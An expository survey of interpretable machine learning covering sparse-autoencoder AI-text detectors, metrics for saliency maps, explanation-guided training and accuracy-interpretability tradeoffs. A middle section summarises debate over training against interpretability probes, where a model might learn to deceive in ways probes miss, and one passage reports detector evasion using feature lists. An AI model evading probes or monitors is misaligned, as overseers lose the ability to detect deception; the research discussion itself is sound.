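Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem with shortcuts, and people whose writing is flagged may want to know the reason. The most accurate detectors are fine-tuned neural networks that give only a score. Stylometric models are easier to interpret because they count features such as punctuation marks and parts of speech, but they are much less accurate. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tried to make a detector that is both accurate and interpretable.

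Their pipeline has four stages:

1. Fine-tune Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, to distinguish AI-written from human text.
2. Train sparse autoencoders on the network's internal activations at four depths.
3. Have another language model describe each feature the autoencoders find, and discard the features whose descriptions are poor.
4. Train a simple linear classifier on the features that remain.

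A sparse autoencoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features h, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs x from h. Its loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the reconstruction and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the features' absolute values. The second term keeps most features at zero. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and the hope is that each feature will respond to only one.

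The language model receives passages that activate a feature to different degrees and describes the feature in up to 20 words. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. Dugan and colleagues keep the feature only if the correlation between the estimated and actual rankings is above 0.7.

The final classifier takes each feature's highest value in the document, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. If three features contribute 1.0, 0.8 and −0.9 and nothing else contributes, the total is 0.9, which corresponds to a 71% probability that AI wrote the text. A reader can see the three contributions along with their descriptions.

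This differs from explanation-guided training because nothing from the last two stages is used to train the network. The descriptions determine which features the final classifier may use.

Dugan and colleagues also built two versions that skip the first stage and use Gemma as it was before fine-tuning. One adapts existing autoencoders to the training texts, and the other uses them unchanged. The table shows the percentage of AI-written texts caught at a false positive rate of 5%. All the detectors were trained on data from the COLING shared task, a competition in detecting AI text. The first results column covers familiar text, and the others cover out-of-distribution text, including the separate RAID benchmark.

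| Detector | Familiar text | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 98.9 | 77.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Stylometric model | 36.2 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 43.6 |
| Readable, from the fine-tuned network | 96.7 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| Readable, from the original network, adapted autoencoders | 81.4 | 92.3 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Readable, from the original network, unchanged autoencoders | 75.5 | 80.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |

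The best readable classifier detects 81.4% of familiar texts, compared with 98.9% for the fine-tuned network. On the COLING test set, the readable classifier does better, with 89.2% compared with 53.2% for the network. Both clearly outperform the stylometric model.

The classifier with those scores uses the original network, not the fine-tuned detector, so its results don't show that making a detector readable helps it generalize. The version that follows all four stages inherits the detector's weakness on unfamiliar text. It stays close to the fine-tuned network on familiar text and on the COLING test set, but is about ten points worse on the other two sets.

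The reversal probably happened because fine-tuning made the network specialize in the training texts. Yermakov and colleagues similarly found that, for deepfakes, changing very little of a pretrained network gave the best results on unseen data. A linear classifier on the original network's raw activations would test this explanation. Dugan and colleagues don't include one in their comparison, although they cite earlier work in which such classifiers did about as well as classifiers using sparse features.

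Discarding features with poor descriptions shows more directly how much readability reduces detection. For the best readable classifier, it lowered the share of familiar texts caught from 86.8% to 81.4% but made no difference on the COLING test set. With unchanged autoencoders, the share caught on the COLING test set fell from 81.8% to 61.3%. The loss therefore depends heavily on how well the autoencoders suit the texts.

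### What the readable features reveal

Dugan and colleagues used the same pipeline on academic peer reviews, where every detector they trained was almost perfect. The features may explain this result. One responds to double colons after bold section headings, which occur in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. Others respond to the words "thorough" and "potential". Human reviewers more often begin sentences with "I" or use "seems" to express an opinion.

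Such features may be shortcuts that stop working when someone asks for a different format, or they may be genuine tendencies of the models. Dugan and colleagues let whoever runs the detector decide which they are, by inspecting each feature and removing it if necessary.

The descriptions can also help someone avoid detection. Dugan and colleagues asked a language model to make AI-written documents sound more human while changing less than 30% of the words. A simple request changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts, but giving the model a list of the active features, updated in each of three rounds, changed between 60% and 100%. A university that shows students the reasons for a verdict would give them much the same list.

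### Training a detector to write its reasons

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents TELL, a large language model that detects AI-written text. It copies out the document and marks passages as signs of human or AI writing, giving each mark a score and a written reason. In one example, the reason is that the passage describes a system as using two servers but then gives both roles to the same one.

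TELL first learned this format from about 2,300 annotated examples, most of which came from another language model that compared human texts with AI-edited versions. At that point it was a poor detector, with an AUC of 0.638. Creo and Ranganath then trained it on texts from ten public collections using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. This raised the AUC to 0.927.

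TELL learns to produce explanations itself, whereas Dugan and colleagues extract readable features from a network and build a separate linear classifier on them. Anyone can add up the features' contributions to get that classifier's verdict. TELL's reasons are easier to understand, but they come from a network with about 120 billion parameters and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

TELL caught 63.8% of AI-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. MAGE, a competing detector, had almost the same AUC, 0.913, but caught only 4.2% at that rate, so it would be little use to a university that wants to avoid false accusations. TELL's 5,000 test texts came from the same ten collections as its training data, which gave it an advantage over detectors trained on other data. Those collections include COLING and RAID, so TELL's scores can't be compared with Dugan and colleagues' results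 on unfamiliar text.

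## Whether the explanations themselves improve

To show that training improved a model's explanations as well as its accuracy, researchers need a way to score explanations, and they have not agreed on one. Some scores compare an attribution map with the outline of the object or with the parts people consider important. Others compare it with the model's behaviour. A map can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

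### Measures of explanation quality

| Measure | Calculation | What scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Area ratio | Share of the image where the map exceeds half its peak | A wide map, wherever it falls |
| Box overlap | Share of images where a box around the strongest part of the map matches the labelled box | A map with the size and position of the object |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object | A map whose peaks fall on the object |
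| Human agreement | Correlation with a map of what people consider important | A map that ranks regions as people do |
| Deletion | Speed at which the class score falls as the top-ranked pixels disappear | A map that finds what the model depends on |
| Insertion | Speed at which the class score rises as the top-ranked pixels appear on a blank image | A map that finds what the model depends on |
| REVEL | Five scores for explanations such as LIME's | Varies by score |

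Bertoin and colleagues measure box overlap by counting a hit when the area shared by the object's box and the map's box is at least half of the total area they cover. If the object's box is 100 pixels square and the map's box lies inside it, a map box 80 pixels square gives a ratio of 0.64, which is a hit, while one 60 pixels square gives 0.36, which is a miss. A map that marks only a dog's face can therefore miss even if the network uses only the face.

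Relevance rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the object contains and counts the share that lie on the object. In this small map, the object covers the four cells in bold:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | **9** | **6** | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | **5** | **3** | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The four highest scores are 9, 7, 6 and 5. Three of them are on the object, so the rank accuracy is 75%. Rank accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so if the 9 became 90, it would stay at 75%, while the share of total attribution on the object would rise from 57.5% to 86%. A random map would have a rank accuracy of 25% on average, because the object covers a quarter of the grid. High rank accuracy is therefore easier to reach when the object is large.

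The score also depends heavily on the attribution method. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested several methods on questions about artificial scenes, where the object each question is about is known. Average rank accuracy was 0.72 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Integrated Gradients reached 0.65.

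Measuring how well a network's explanations agree with people's requires data on what people consider important. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used two online games in which players reveal the parts of a photograph that should help a partner recognize the object. They compared how the human and network maps rank pixels by importance, then divided the correlation by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the human players, so a raw correlation of 0.33 counts as 50% agreement. A network can earn part of this score just by focusing on the middle of the picture. The average of all the human maps, which is the same for every photograph, agreed with individual human maps better than half of the 84 networks did.

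Deletion and insertion tests need no human judgment, but they make the model classify strange, partly empty images. They also make maps from different models hard to compare. In a standard deletion test, a fast fall in the class score indicates a good map. Gururaj and colleagues used ordered deletion to grade their point-cloud networks rather than the maps, so they treated a slow fall as good. Training with missing points made those networks more robust, which would make their maps look worse on a standard deletion test.

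REVEL scores the small linear model that LIME fits around one prediction. Local concordance measures how well this linear model matches the network on the original image, and local fidelity measures how well it matches on altered copies. Prescriptivity measures the match on the nearest altered copy that changes the predicted class. Conciseness is higher when a few features account for most of the importance, and robustness is higher when repeated runs of LIME give similar explanations.

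Conciseness and area ratio pull in opposite directions, so the same change in a map could count as an improvement or a deterioration.

### What changed in the reported maps

SGDrop's maps covered about ten times as much of the image as those of an ordinary VGG16 and matched the labelled boxes far more often. The two results are related, because a narrow map usually produces a box that is too small.

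Width also depends on the height of the peak. Suppose four cells score 10, 4, 4 and 3. Only the first exceeds half the peak, so the area ratio is 25%. If the 10 falls to 6, the ratio rises to 75%, even though the other three scores stay the same. SGDrop removes the highest-scoring features during training, so it may widen maps partly by lowering their peaks.

The gain in agreement with human maps is more informative, because SGDrop never trains on them. Standard dropout achieved only about 30% of that gain. Some of SGDrop's gain could still come from wider maps that cover more of the image centre.

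RelDrop changed its maps much less. Gururaj and colleagues measured rank accuracy on 12,419 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The table gives the averages in percent.

| Network | Nothing hidden | Random Erasing | RelDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.68 | 59.72 | 60.02 |
| ResNet-34 | 58.83 | 59.19 | 59.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 61.74 | 62.23 | 62.47 |
| ResNet-101 | 56.89 | 57.91 | 57.72 |

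RelDrop gained less than one point over ordinary training on every network, and on ResNet-101 it did worse than Random Erasing. Random Erasing achieved 73% of RelDrop's average gain. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. The results suggest that hiding the most relevant region did not make the networks rely more on the background, a risk Gururaj and colleagues had identified.

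Luengo and Herrera evaluated X-SHIELD by applying the REVEL scores to LIME explanations of 300 test images. X-SHIELD scored significantly better than R-SHIELD, the version that hides random squares, on every measure except prescriptivity, where it scored significantly worse. Both methods scored close to the maximum on concordance and fidelity, so the differences on those two measures matter little.

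These tests treat each image as a separate observation, so they can show that two trained networks differ, but not whether the difference would remain after retraining. More importantly, Luengo and Herrera compare X-SHIELD's explanations only with those of R-SHIELD, which hides random squares. X-SHIELD did better on most scores, but without scores from an ordinary network, there is no evidence that it improved explanations.

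### Training and grading with the same kind of map

If training changes a network's gradient maps and researchers then grade those maps, a better score may show only that training achieved its objective. Luengo and Herrera make this criticism of earlier work, including saliency guided training, which they say relied entirely on gradient size to judge explanations.

Testing X-SHIELD with LIME largely avoids overlap between training and testing, because X-SHIELD selects features by gradient. But both methods divide each image into the same 64 squares and hide some of them. The overlap is more direct for RelDrop, since relevance propagation guided its training and apparently also produced the maps for the rank-accuracy test.

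The most striking gain in agreement with human maps came from Fel and colleagues, who trained networks with a loss that compares the strongest parts of the network's map and the human map at several resolutions. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), this raised a vision transformer's agreement from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. The test images were new, so the network had not just memorized the human maps. But both training and testing used plain gradients to compute the network's maps, so another attribution method might show a smaller change. The higher accuracy is separate evidence that training changed more than the maps.

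A better test is to train a model on one form of explanation and grade it on another. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with language models that explain their own predictions. Some models learned to list the words that supported a prediction, then had to give a quite different form of explanation that they had never practised, such as a rewritten sentence that would lead to a different prediction. These explanations were more faithful than before training.

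### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Area, box overlap, rank accuracy and human agreement do not measure whether an explanation shows what the network uses. Suppose a network recognizes cows by the grass around them. A faithful map would mark the grass and have low rank accuracy, while a misleading map that marked the cow would score better and probably please more people. Using a different attribution method does not help if both methods are wrong about what the network uses.

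Sanity checks test whether a saliency map depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones. A map that looks the same afterwards can't be explaining what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test, but Grad-CAM passed. However, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) shows that passing is not enough to make a method reliable.

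They built a VGG16-style network and permanently set some of its weights to zero so that it cannot use the bottom 24% of an image. It classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. They then tested it on images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class at the bottom. The table compares the strength of the map in the unseen strip with that of the whole map. A correct map would score zero, and a completely uniform one would score about 49.

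| Method | Stacked photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The error occurs because most of these methods give each feature map a single weight. Suppose a feature map has an activation of 2 at the top of the image and 3 at the bottom, and the classifier uses only the top value. The gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and assigns 1 to the top and 1.5 to the bottom, so the unused part looks more important. HiResCAM keeps the gradients separate and correctly assigns 2 and 0.

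SGDrop does the same, so it avoids this error when it chooses what to remove. The error also can't occur at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where averaging each feature map gives every position the same gradient. The error matters more for methods that train VGG-style networks on Grad-CAM maps, because the training may correct attention to a region the network was already ignoring.

### Accuracy and explanation quality across networks

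If better explanations and higher accuracy naturally went together, more accurate networks should have better attribution maps even without special training. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, found this relationship when they compared seven networks on photographs of birds and of the kahikatea, a New Zealand tree, using four attribution methods. Their quality score is an AUC that treats pixels on the object as positive cases. Across the networks, its correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.79.

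Seven networks are too few for a firm conclusion. On the bird photographs, the relationship depends on AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the seven. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published figures are −0.03, 0.13, −0.52 and 0.15 for the four methods. On the tree photographs, the best network classified only six more of the 108 test images correctly than the worst.

Jia and colleagues also found that accuracy and map quality rose together during training for every network, though one need not have caused the other. They then tried using map quality to help choose which version of each network to keep from its 50 training epochs. When accuracy made up 70% of the selection score and map quality 30%, the chosen versions were on average 0.25 points more accurate than those chosen by accuracy alone. Five of the seven networks improved, one was unchanged and one got worse.

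Fel and colleagues found nearly the opposite with 84 networks. Agreement with human maps peaked at 38% for DenseNet121 and then fell as networks became more accurate. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had 22% agreement, no higher than that of a network with 63% accuracy.

The two results may be compatible. Most of the networks Jia and colleagues tested are no more accurate on ImageNet than DenseNet121, so their study mainly covers the range before the decline.

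Another possible explanation for the tradeoff is that gradient maps work less well on newer networks, which would make those networks' agreement with people look worse than it is. Fel and colleagues have some evidence against this. They gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal, and varied how many of the important pixels were visible. The tradeoff also appeared on this task, where comparing people and networks requires no attribution map from the network.

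Smaller studies show no consistent relationship between accuracy and explanation quality. Among the four ordinary ResNets in the RelDrop experiments, the most accurate had the lowest rank accuracy. *A Comparative Analysis of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM* (Bhavikatti, 2026) compared eight ways of turning programs into images and found that accuracy and faithfulness were "not directly correlated". The result seems to depend on which networks a study includes and whether it measures faithfulness or agreement with people.

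### When training puts pressure on the explanation

A network can satisfy a penalty on its explanations by changing what it computes, or by changing the explanation alone. Suppose a shortcut x is always −1 or 1, and the network's log-odds are

4 · tanh(10x)

The tanh curve levels off on both sides, so the output is almost exactly −4 or 4 and depends entirely on the shortcut. The gradient at those points is less than a millionth, so a penalty on it would be close to zero even though the network still relied on the shortcut just as much.

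Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe how Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned networks with a loss designed to make Grad-CAM maps unreliable. Ordinary explanation-guided training does not aim for this. On Decoy MNIST, the recovery in test accuracy showed that the gradient penalty had changed the network's computation. Without such a test, a better map could mean that the computation changed or that only the map did.

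AI safety researchers are divided over a similar concern. They often use probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations for signs of behavior such as deception. If developers penalize the model whenever the probe detects deception, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive in ways the probe misses.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) calls training on interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique" and argues that developers should train only on a model's final output. The tools would then remain an independent check, like a held-out test set. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same basic argument in 2022.

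In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda argues against treating such training as taboo. All training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason. Nanda adds that interpretability includes several methods, so others may still work after one kind of probe fails, and that its value as a final check is not yet established.

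The risk probably depends on the method. Nanda worries most about repeatedly retraining the probe as the model trains, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. Nanda is less worried about using the probe's score only as a reward, without passing gradients through it. One reply to the essay suggests that rewards may be riskier, because they may teach the model to evade probes in general, whereas gradients may teach it to evade that particular probe. Nanda replies that only experiments can settle this.

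Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues for using these signals in training. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, accepts that simple versions fail. If the data require a concept and developers remove its direction from the gradient, the model learns to represent it another way. But Goodfire reports success with using a probe to reward a model for avoiding false statements. The probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, which training can't alter. After billions of tokens of training, the model made fewer false statements, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. Goodfire published work on this problem as *Features as Rewards* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026).

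Goodfire also proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, much as X-SHIELD is graded with LIME. This works only if training against the first set does not also weaken the second. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) leaves open whether choosing which parts of a gradient to apply avoids the usual failure.

Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about current language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends research on a different design, in which a system's beliefs and desires are separate and trained separately. The interpretability tool would read the beliefs, and the reward based on its readings would change only the desires, so training would not directly push the beliefs into a form the tool can't read. Byrnes later added a correction that the reward could still reinforce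 a deceptive plan if the system happened to find one that the tool missed.

The dispute is partly about who has to provide the evidence. One critic who replied to Nanda expects AI companies to use any technique that helps until someone proves it hides bad behaviour, but thinks the companies should have to show it is safe first. Nanda thinks the hiding is easy to test for and that those tests are a high priority. Nanda also thinks researchers would need to show, in addition, that the technique fails at its purpose or disables a safety tool that matters.

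## When a tradeoff remains

Explanation-guided training narrows the choice of networks. Let H be all the networks that an architecture can represent, and H_I the ones that also meet the constraint, for example by keeping their attribution maps on the object. H_I is part of H, so its lowest training error can't be below the lowest in H:

min { E(h) : h ∈ H } ≤ min { E(h) : h ∈ H_I }

Here E(h) is the training error of network h. The same limit applies to guided dropout and to penalties in the loss, because they also return some network from H. It does not apply to methods that enlarge the network, such as IMPACTX, which adds a second branch.

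Error on new data is the training error plus the generalization gap. If an unconstrained network has 1% error in training and 15% on new data, a constrained network with 4% training error does better only if its gap is below 11 points. A constraint can also help when the test data come from a different source, where the patterns it ruled out no longer hold. Finally, it can help gradient descent, which rarely reaches the lowest possible training error, find a better solution. This last gain may disappear when the unconstrained network trains for longer, and the apparent benefit of feature rankings in Fouladi and Rahmani's linear model is probably a gain of this kind.

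### An example with a shortcut

Suppose a classifier has only two yes-or-no features. The true feature matches the label in 85% of cases, both in the training data and after the data shifts. The shortcut matches it in 95% of cases in the training data but only 50% after the shift. If the two features err independently, a network free to use both will follow the shortcut whenever they disagree, because the shortcut was more reliable in training. Its accuracy therefore falls from 95% to 50% after the shift, while a network that ignores the shortcut stays at 85%.

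If a share q of future cases comes from the shifted source, the unconstrained network's accuracy in percent is

95(1 − q) + 50q = 95 − 45q

This equals 85 when q is 10/45, so the constraint improves overall accuracy once more than about 22% of cases are shifted. If the shortcut reversed after the shift and matched only 5% of labels, the threshold would fall to about 11%.

On an ordinary test set, q is zero and the constraint appears to lower accuracy by ten points. More training data would not help the unconstrained network, because it has not overfitted and the shortcut is the better predictor in its training data.

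### Approximation error and estimation error

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses when a constraint of this kind raises or lowers accuracy. The paper leaves "interpretable" undefined and assumes only that someone can sort the classifiers in H into an interpretable subset, H_I, and the rest. In one example, H_I contains the networks whose highlighted image regions make sense to human annotators. Training with target maps has a similar aim.

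Their analysis splits a classifier's error on new data into two parts. Approximation error is the lowest error any classifier in the class could achieve. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a classifier using a limited sample. Moving from H to H_I can raise the approximation error but never lower it. The move often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise.

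The balance between approximation error and estimation error depends on the amount of data. Suppose the approximation error is 4% without the constraint and 6% with it, and the estimation errors start at 9% and 3% and fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. The constrained model then has the lower total error until the dataset is nine times its starting size, and the unconstrained model has the lower total error beyond that.

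| Training data | Error without the constraint | Error with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 4 + 9 = 13% | 6 + 3 = 9% |
| 9 times as much | 4 + 3 = 7% | 6 + 1 = 7% |
| 100 times as much | 4 + 0.9 = 4.9% | 6 + 0.3 = 6.3% |

A constraint that helps when data is scarce becomes harmful as the dataset grows. A standard bound on the generalization gap is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the model class can label in every possible way. Dziugaite and colleagues add that a class with a very large VC dimension may have a much smaller effective capacity on the data at hand. In that case, the constraint stops helping at a smaller m.

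A smaller class does not always have a smaller gap, either. When a class contains a nearly perfect classifier, the bound on the gap can shrink like C/m instead of √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.04 for a class of capacity 400 that contains such a classifier, compared with 0.1 for a constrained class of capacity 100 that doesn't. This may well apply to photograph classification, where large networks can get close to zero error.

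Constraints can also make learning slower. For example, people can read a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions, such as "fever and cough, or rash and headache, or chest pain". But no efficient algorithm can learn such rules in general unless RP equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Learning becomes feasible if the algorithm may instead write the same rule as a long list of statements that must all hold, each of the form "this or that or the other". With ten features there are 8,000 possible statements of this kind, so the result may be hard to read. Both forms make the same predictions, so requiring the readable one increases computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

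The worst-case gap is guaranteed to shrink only if H_I is chosen independently of the training examples. Explanation-guided training usually breaks this condition because it computes its maps on the training images. The inequality for training error still holds, but the reduction in the gap is no longer guaranteed and has to be tested. Dziugaite and colleagues list the data-dependent case as an open problem.

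### Simple models among the near-optimal ones

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a tradeoff arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. A larger set makes this less likely. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call it the Rashomon set, after Breiman's name for the many different models that fit the same data about equally well. It contains every model f in a class whose training error L(f) satisfies

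L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

where f̂ is the model with the lowest training error and θ is a tolerance. If f̂ gets 20% wrong and θ is one point, every model with an error of at most 21% belongs to the set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that the set takes up.

They prove that a single simple model among the accurate ones is enough for a useful guarantee. Suppose the best complex model would have an error of L* on new data, and at least one simple model comes within γ of it. Then, with probability 1 − ε, the best simple model that an analyst can find has a training error of at most

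L* + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2n)

With n = 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the last term is 1.5 percentage points. If the class of simple models is small, this training error is also a good estimate of the error on new data.

Nobody can check the condition directly, since it concerns error on new data, but a high Rashomon ratio makes it more plausible. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are near-optimal and the simple models are a random sample of all 100,000, 526 simple models are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are near-optimal, the same guarantee requires 5,156 simple models. These numbers are only a rough guide because, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, readable models are not really a random sample.

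They also tried larger and larger model classes, such as deeper decision trees, on 52 public datasets. In every case, the training error first fell and then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio shrank. The point where the error levelled off was often a good choice of complexity. In practice, if several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, that is a sign of a large Rashomon set and suggests that a readable model is worth looking for.

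In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that the set of near-optimal models should be large when labels are noisy. If two models have errors of 5% and 15%, flipping a random 20% of the labels changes the errors to 23% and 29%, so the difference shrinks from ten points to six. The variance of the better model's error on a single example also rises from 0.05 to 0.18, which makes a comparison on a limited sample less reliable. Analysts see larger gaps between training and validation error and respond by choosing a simpler class of models. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is near-optimal. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this increase in share on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

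Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the argument in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* mainly about tabular data with noisy outcomes. But even without noise, many networks can fit equally well if the training data contain redundant evidence. In Waterbirds-100, the type of bird always matches the background during training, so a network that uses only the bird can in principle fit the training data as well as one that uses the background. Requiring the map to stay on the bird therefore need not raise the training error.

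### Comparisons on tabular data

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin, as long as the readable models are modern ones. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found no strict tradeoff between predictive performance and interpretability. They emphasize generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature:

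score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, how risk changes with age.

The choice of readable model makes a large difference in *XNNTab* (2025). The paper introduces a neural network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder to make it readable. It compares this network with three black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees and a plain neural network) and with logistic regression and single decision trees. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, and the dataset codes are the paper's own.

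| Dataset | Best black box | Better of logistic regression and a single tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On average, the two classic methods score 0.061 below the best black box, and XNNTab scores 0.019 below it. Most of this difference comes from one dataset, GE, and on CO even XNNTab is 0.064 behind. The performance lost by using a readable model is therefore small on most of these datasets but not all. The paper also describes its network as "fully interpretable", as it does a decision tree, although a reader may need more effort to follow the network.

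Even among readable models, the more accurate one can be harder to read. In an additive model of bicycle rentals, a single curve describes the effect of the hour. Rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days but around midday on days off, so the curve averages the two patterns. Adding terms for pairs of features lets the model capture both patterns, but it spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces.

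*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise called CALM, which draws separate curves for working days and days off. On the rental data, CALM closed 83% of the gap in error between the additive model and the one with pairs. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than an additive baseline and matched or beat a boosted model with pairs on more than half. It needed about eight extra curves. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from its plots than from the heat maps that show pairs.

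*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Boosted additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, consistently did best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably ahead in classification. The study included no black-box models, so it can't measure the tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy. Methods that search for sparse structures did take significantly longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

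### Comparisons on images

Individual pixels have no meaning, so a readable image classifier must first learn readable features. Concept bottleneck models learn to predict named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predict the class from those concepts. They exceed 70% accuracy on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so they appear both readable and accurate.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how the models achieve this. They gave a classifier the human annotations of the concepts in each photograph, without the photograph itself, and it identified only 37.5% of the species correctly. The annotations are noisy because only one person labelled each image, so this figure is not a strict ceiling on accuracy from the concepts alone. Still, it suggests the models use a good deal of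 information besides the named concepts.

To locate that information, they limited each concept score to a small patch of the image and measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| What each concept score can use | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0 | 32.0 |
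| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing legitimate evidence, since a patch nine pixels wide can't show a wing pattern. But a whole-image score for "curved beak" can also draw on the rest of the bird and the background. Those clues work equally well on the test photographs, so removing them lowers accuracy. Some of the difference may also come from the patch-based models using a different network from the whole-image model.

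Training the 33-pixel model on species labels as well as concepts raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The concept scores became more useful for predicting species but measured the named concepts less accurately.

The most accurate model in the study, a more flexible variant called a concept embedding model, reached 76.9% accuracy, but its concept scores explained little about its predictions. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Even the model limited to small, 33-pixel patches often used the bird's head to predict concepts about its wings and tail when all images of a species had the same concept labels.

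Prototype networks compare parts of an image with learned examples. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, tested the effect of deleting prototypes that are not clearly tied to one class and presumably represent backgrounds. In the best-known network, ProtoPNet, this lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1% on the bird photographs and from 82.6% to 81.8% on cars. On NICO, where they made the test backgrounds differ from the training ones, accuracy went from 90.0% to 90.2%. These changes are all within the variation between runs, though they are what one would expect if backgrounds help only when they are the same in training and testing.

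The most accurate prototype network in the bird experiment, PIPNet, was also compact. It reached 74.0% accuracy using about 68 prototypes per image, compared with more than 1,300 for ProtoPNet. The study doesn't include an ordinary network for comparison, and Schlinge and colleagues describe matching black-box accuracy as an unresolved challenge.

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues) adds layers to the image network ConvNeXt. These layers learn to mask parts of the network's internal feature maps, so the classifier receives only what remains. Training the masks requires only class labels and a target for how much of each map may stay visible. The table compares the ordinary network with a version of AIM that keeps about 35% of each map. Localization is the share of attribution that falls on the object. For the two Waterbirds datasets, the table gives accuracy on the group of images where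 the network does worst.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: AIM | Localization: ordinary | Localization: AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| Hard-ImageNet | 96.2 | 97.1 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| Waterbirds-95 | 81.6 | 92.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 |
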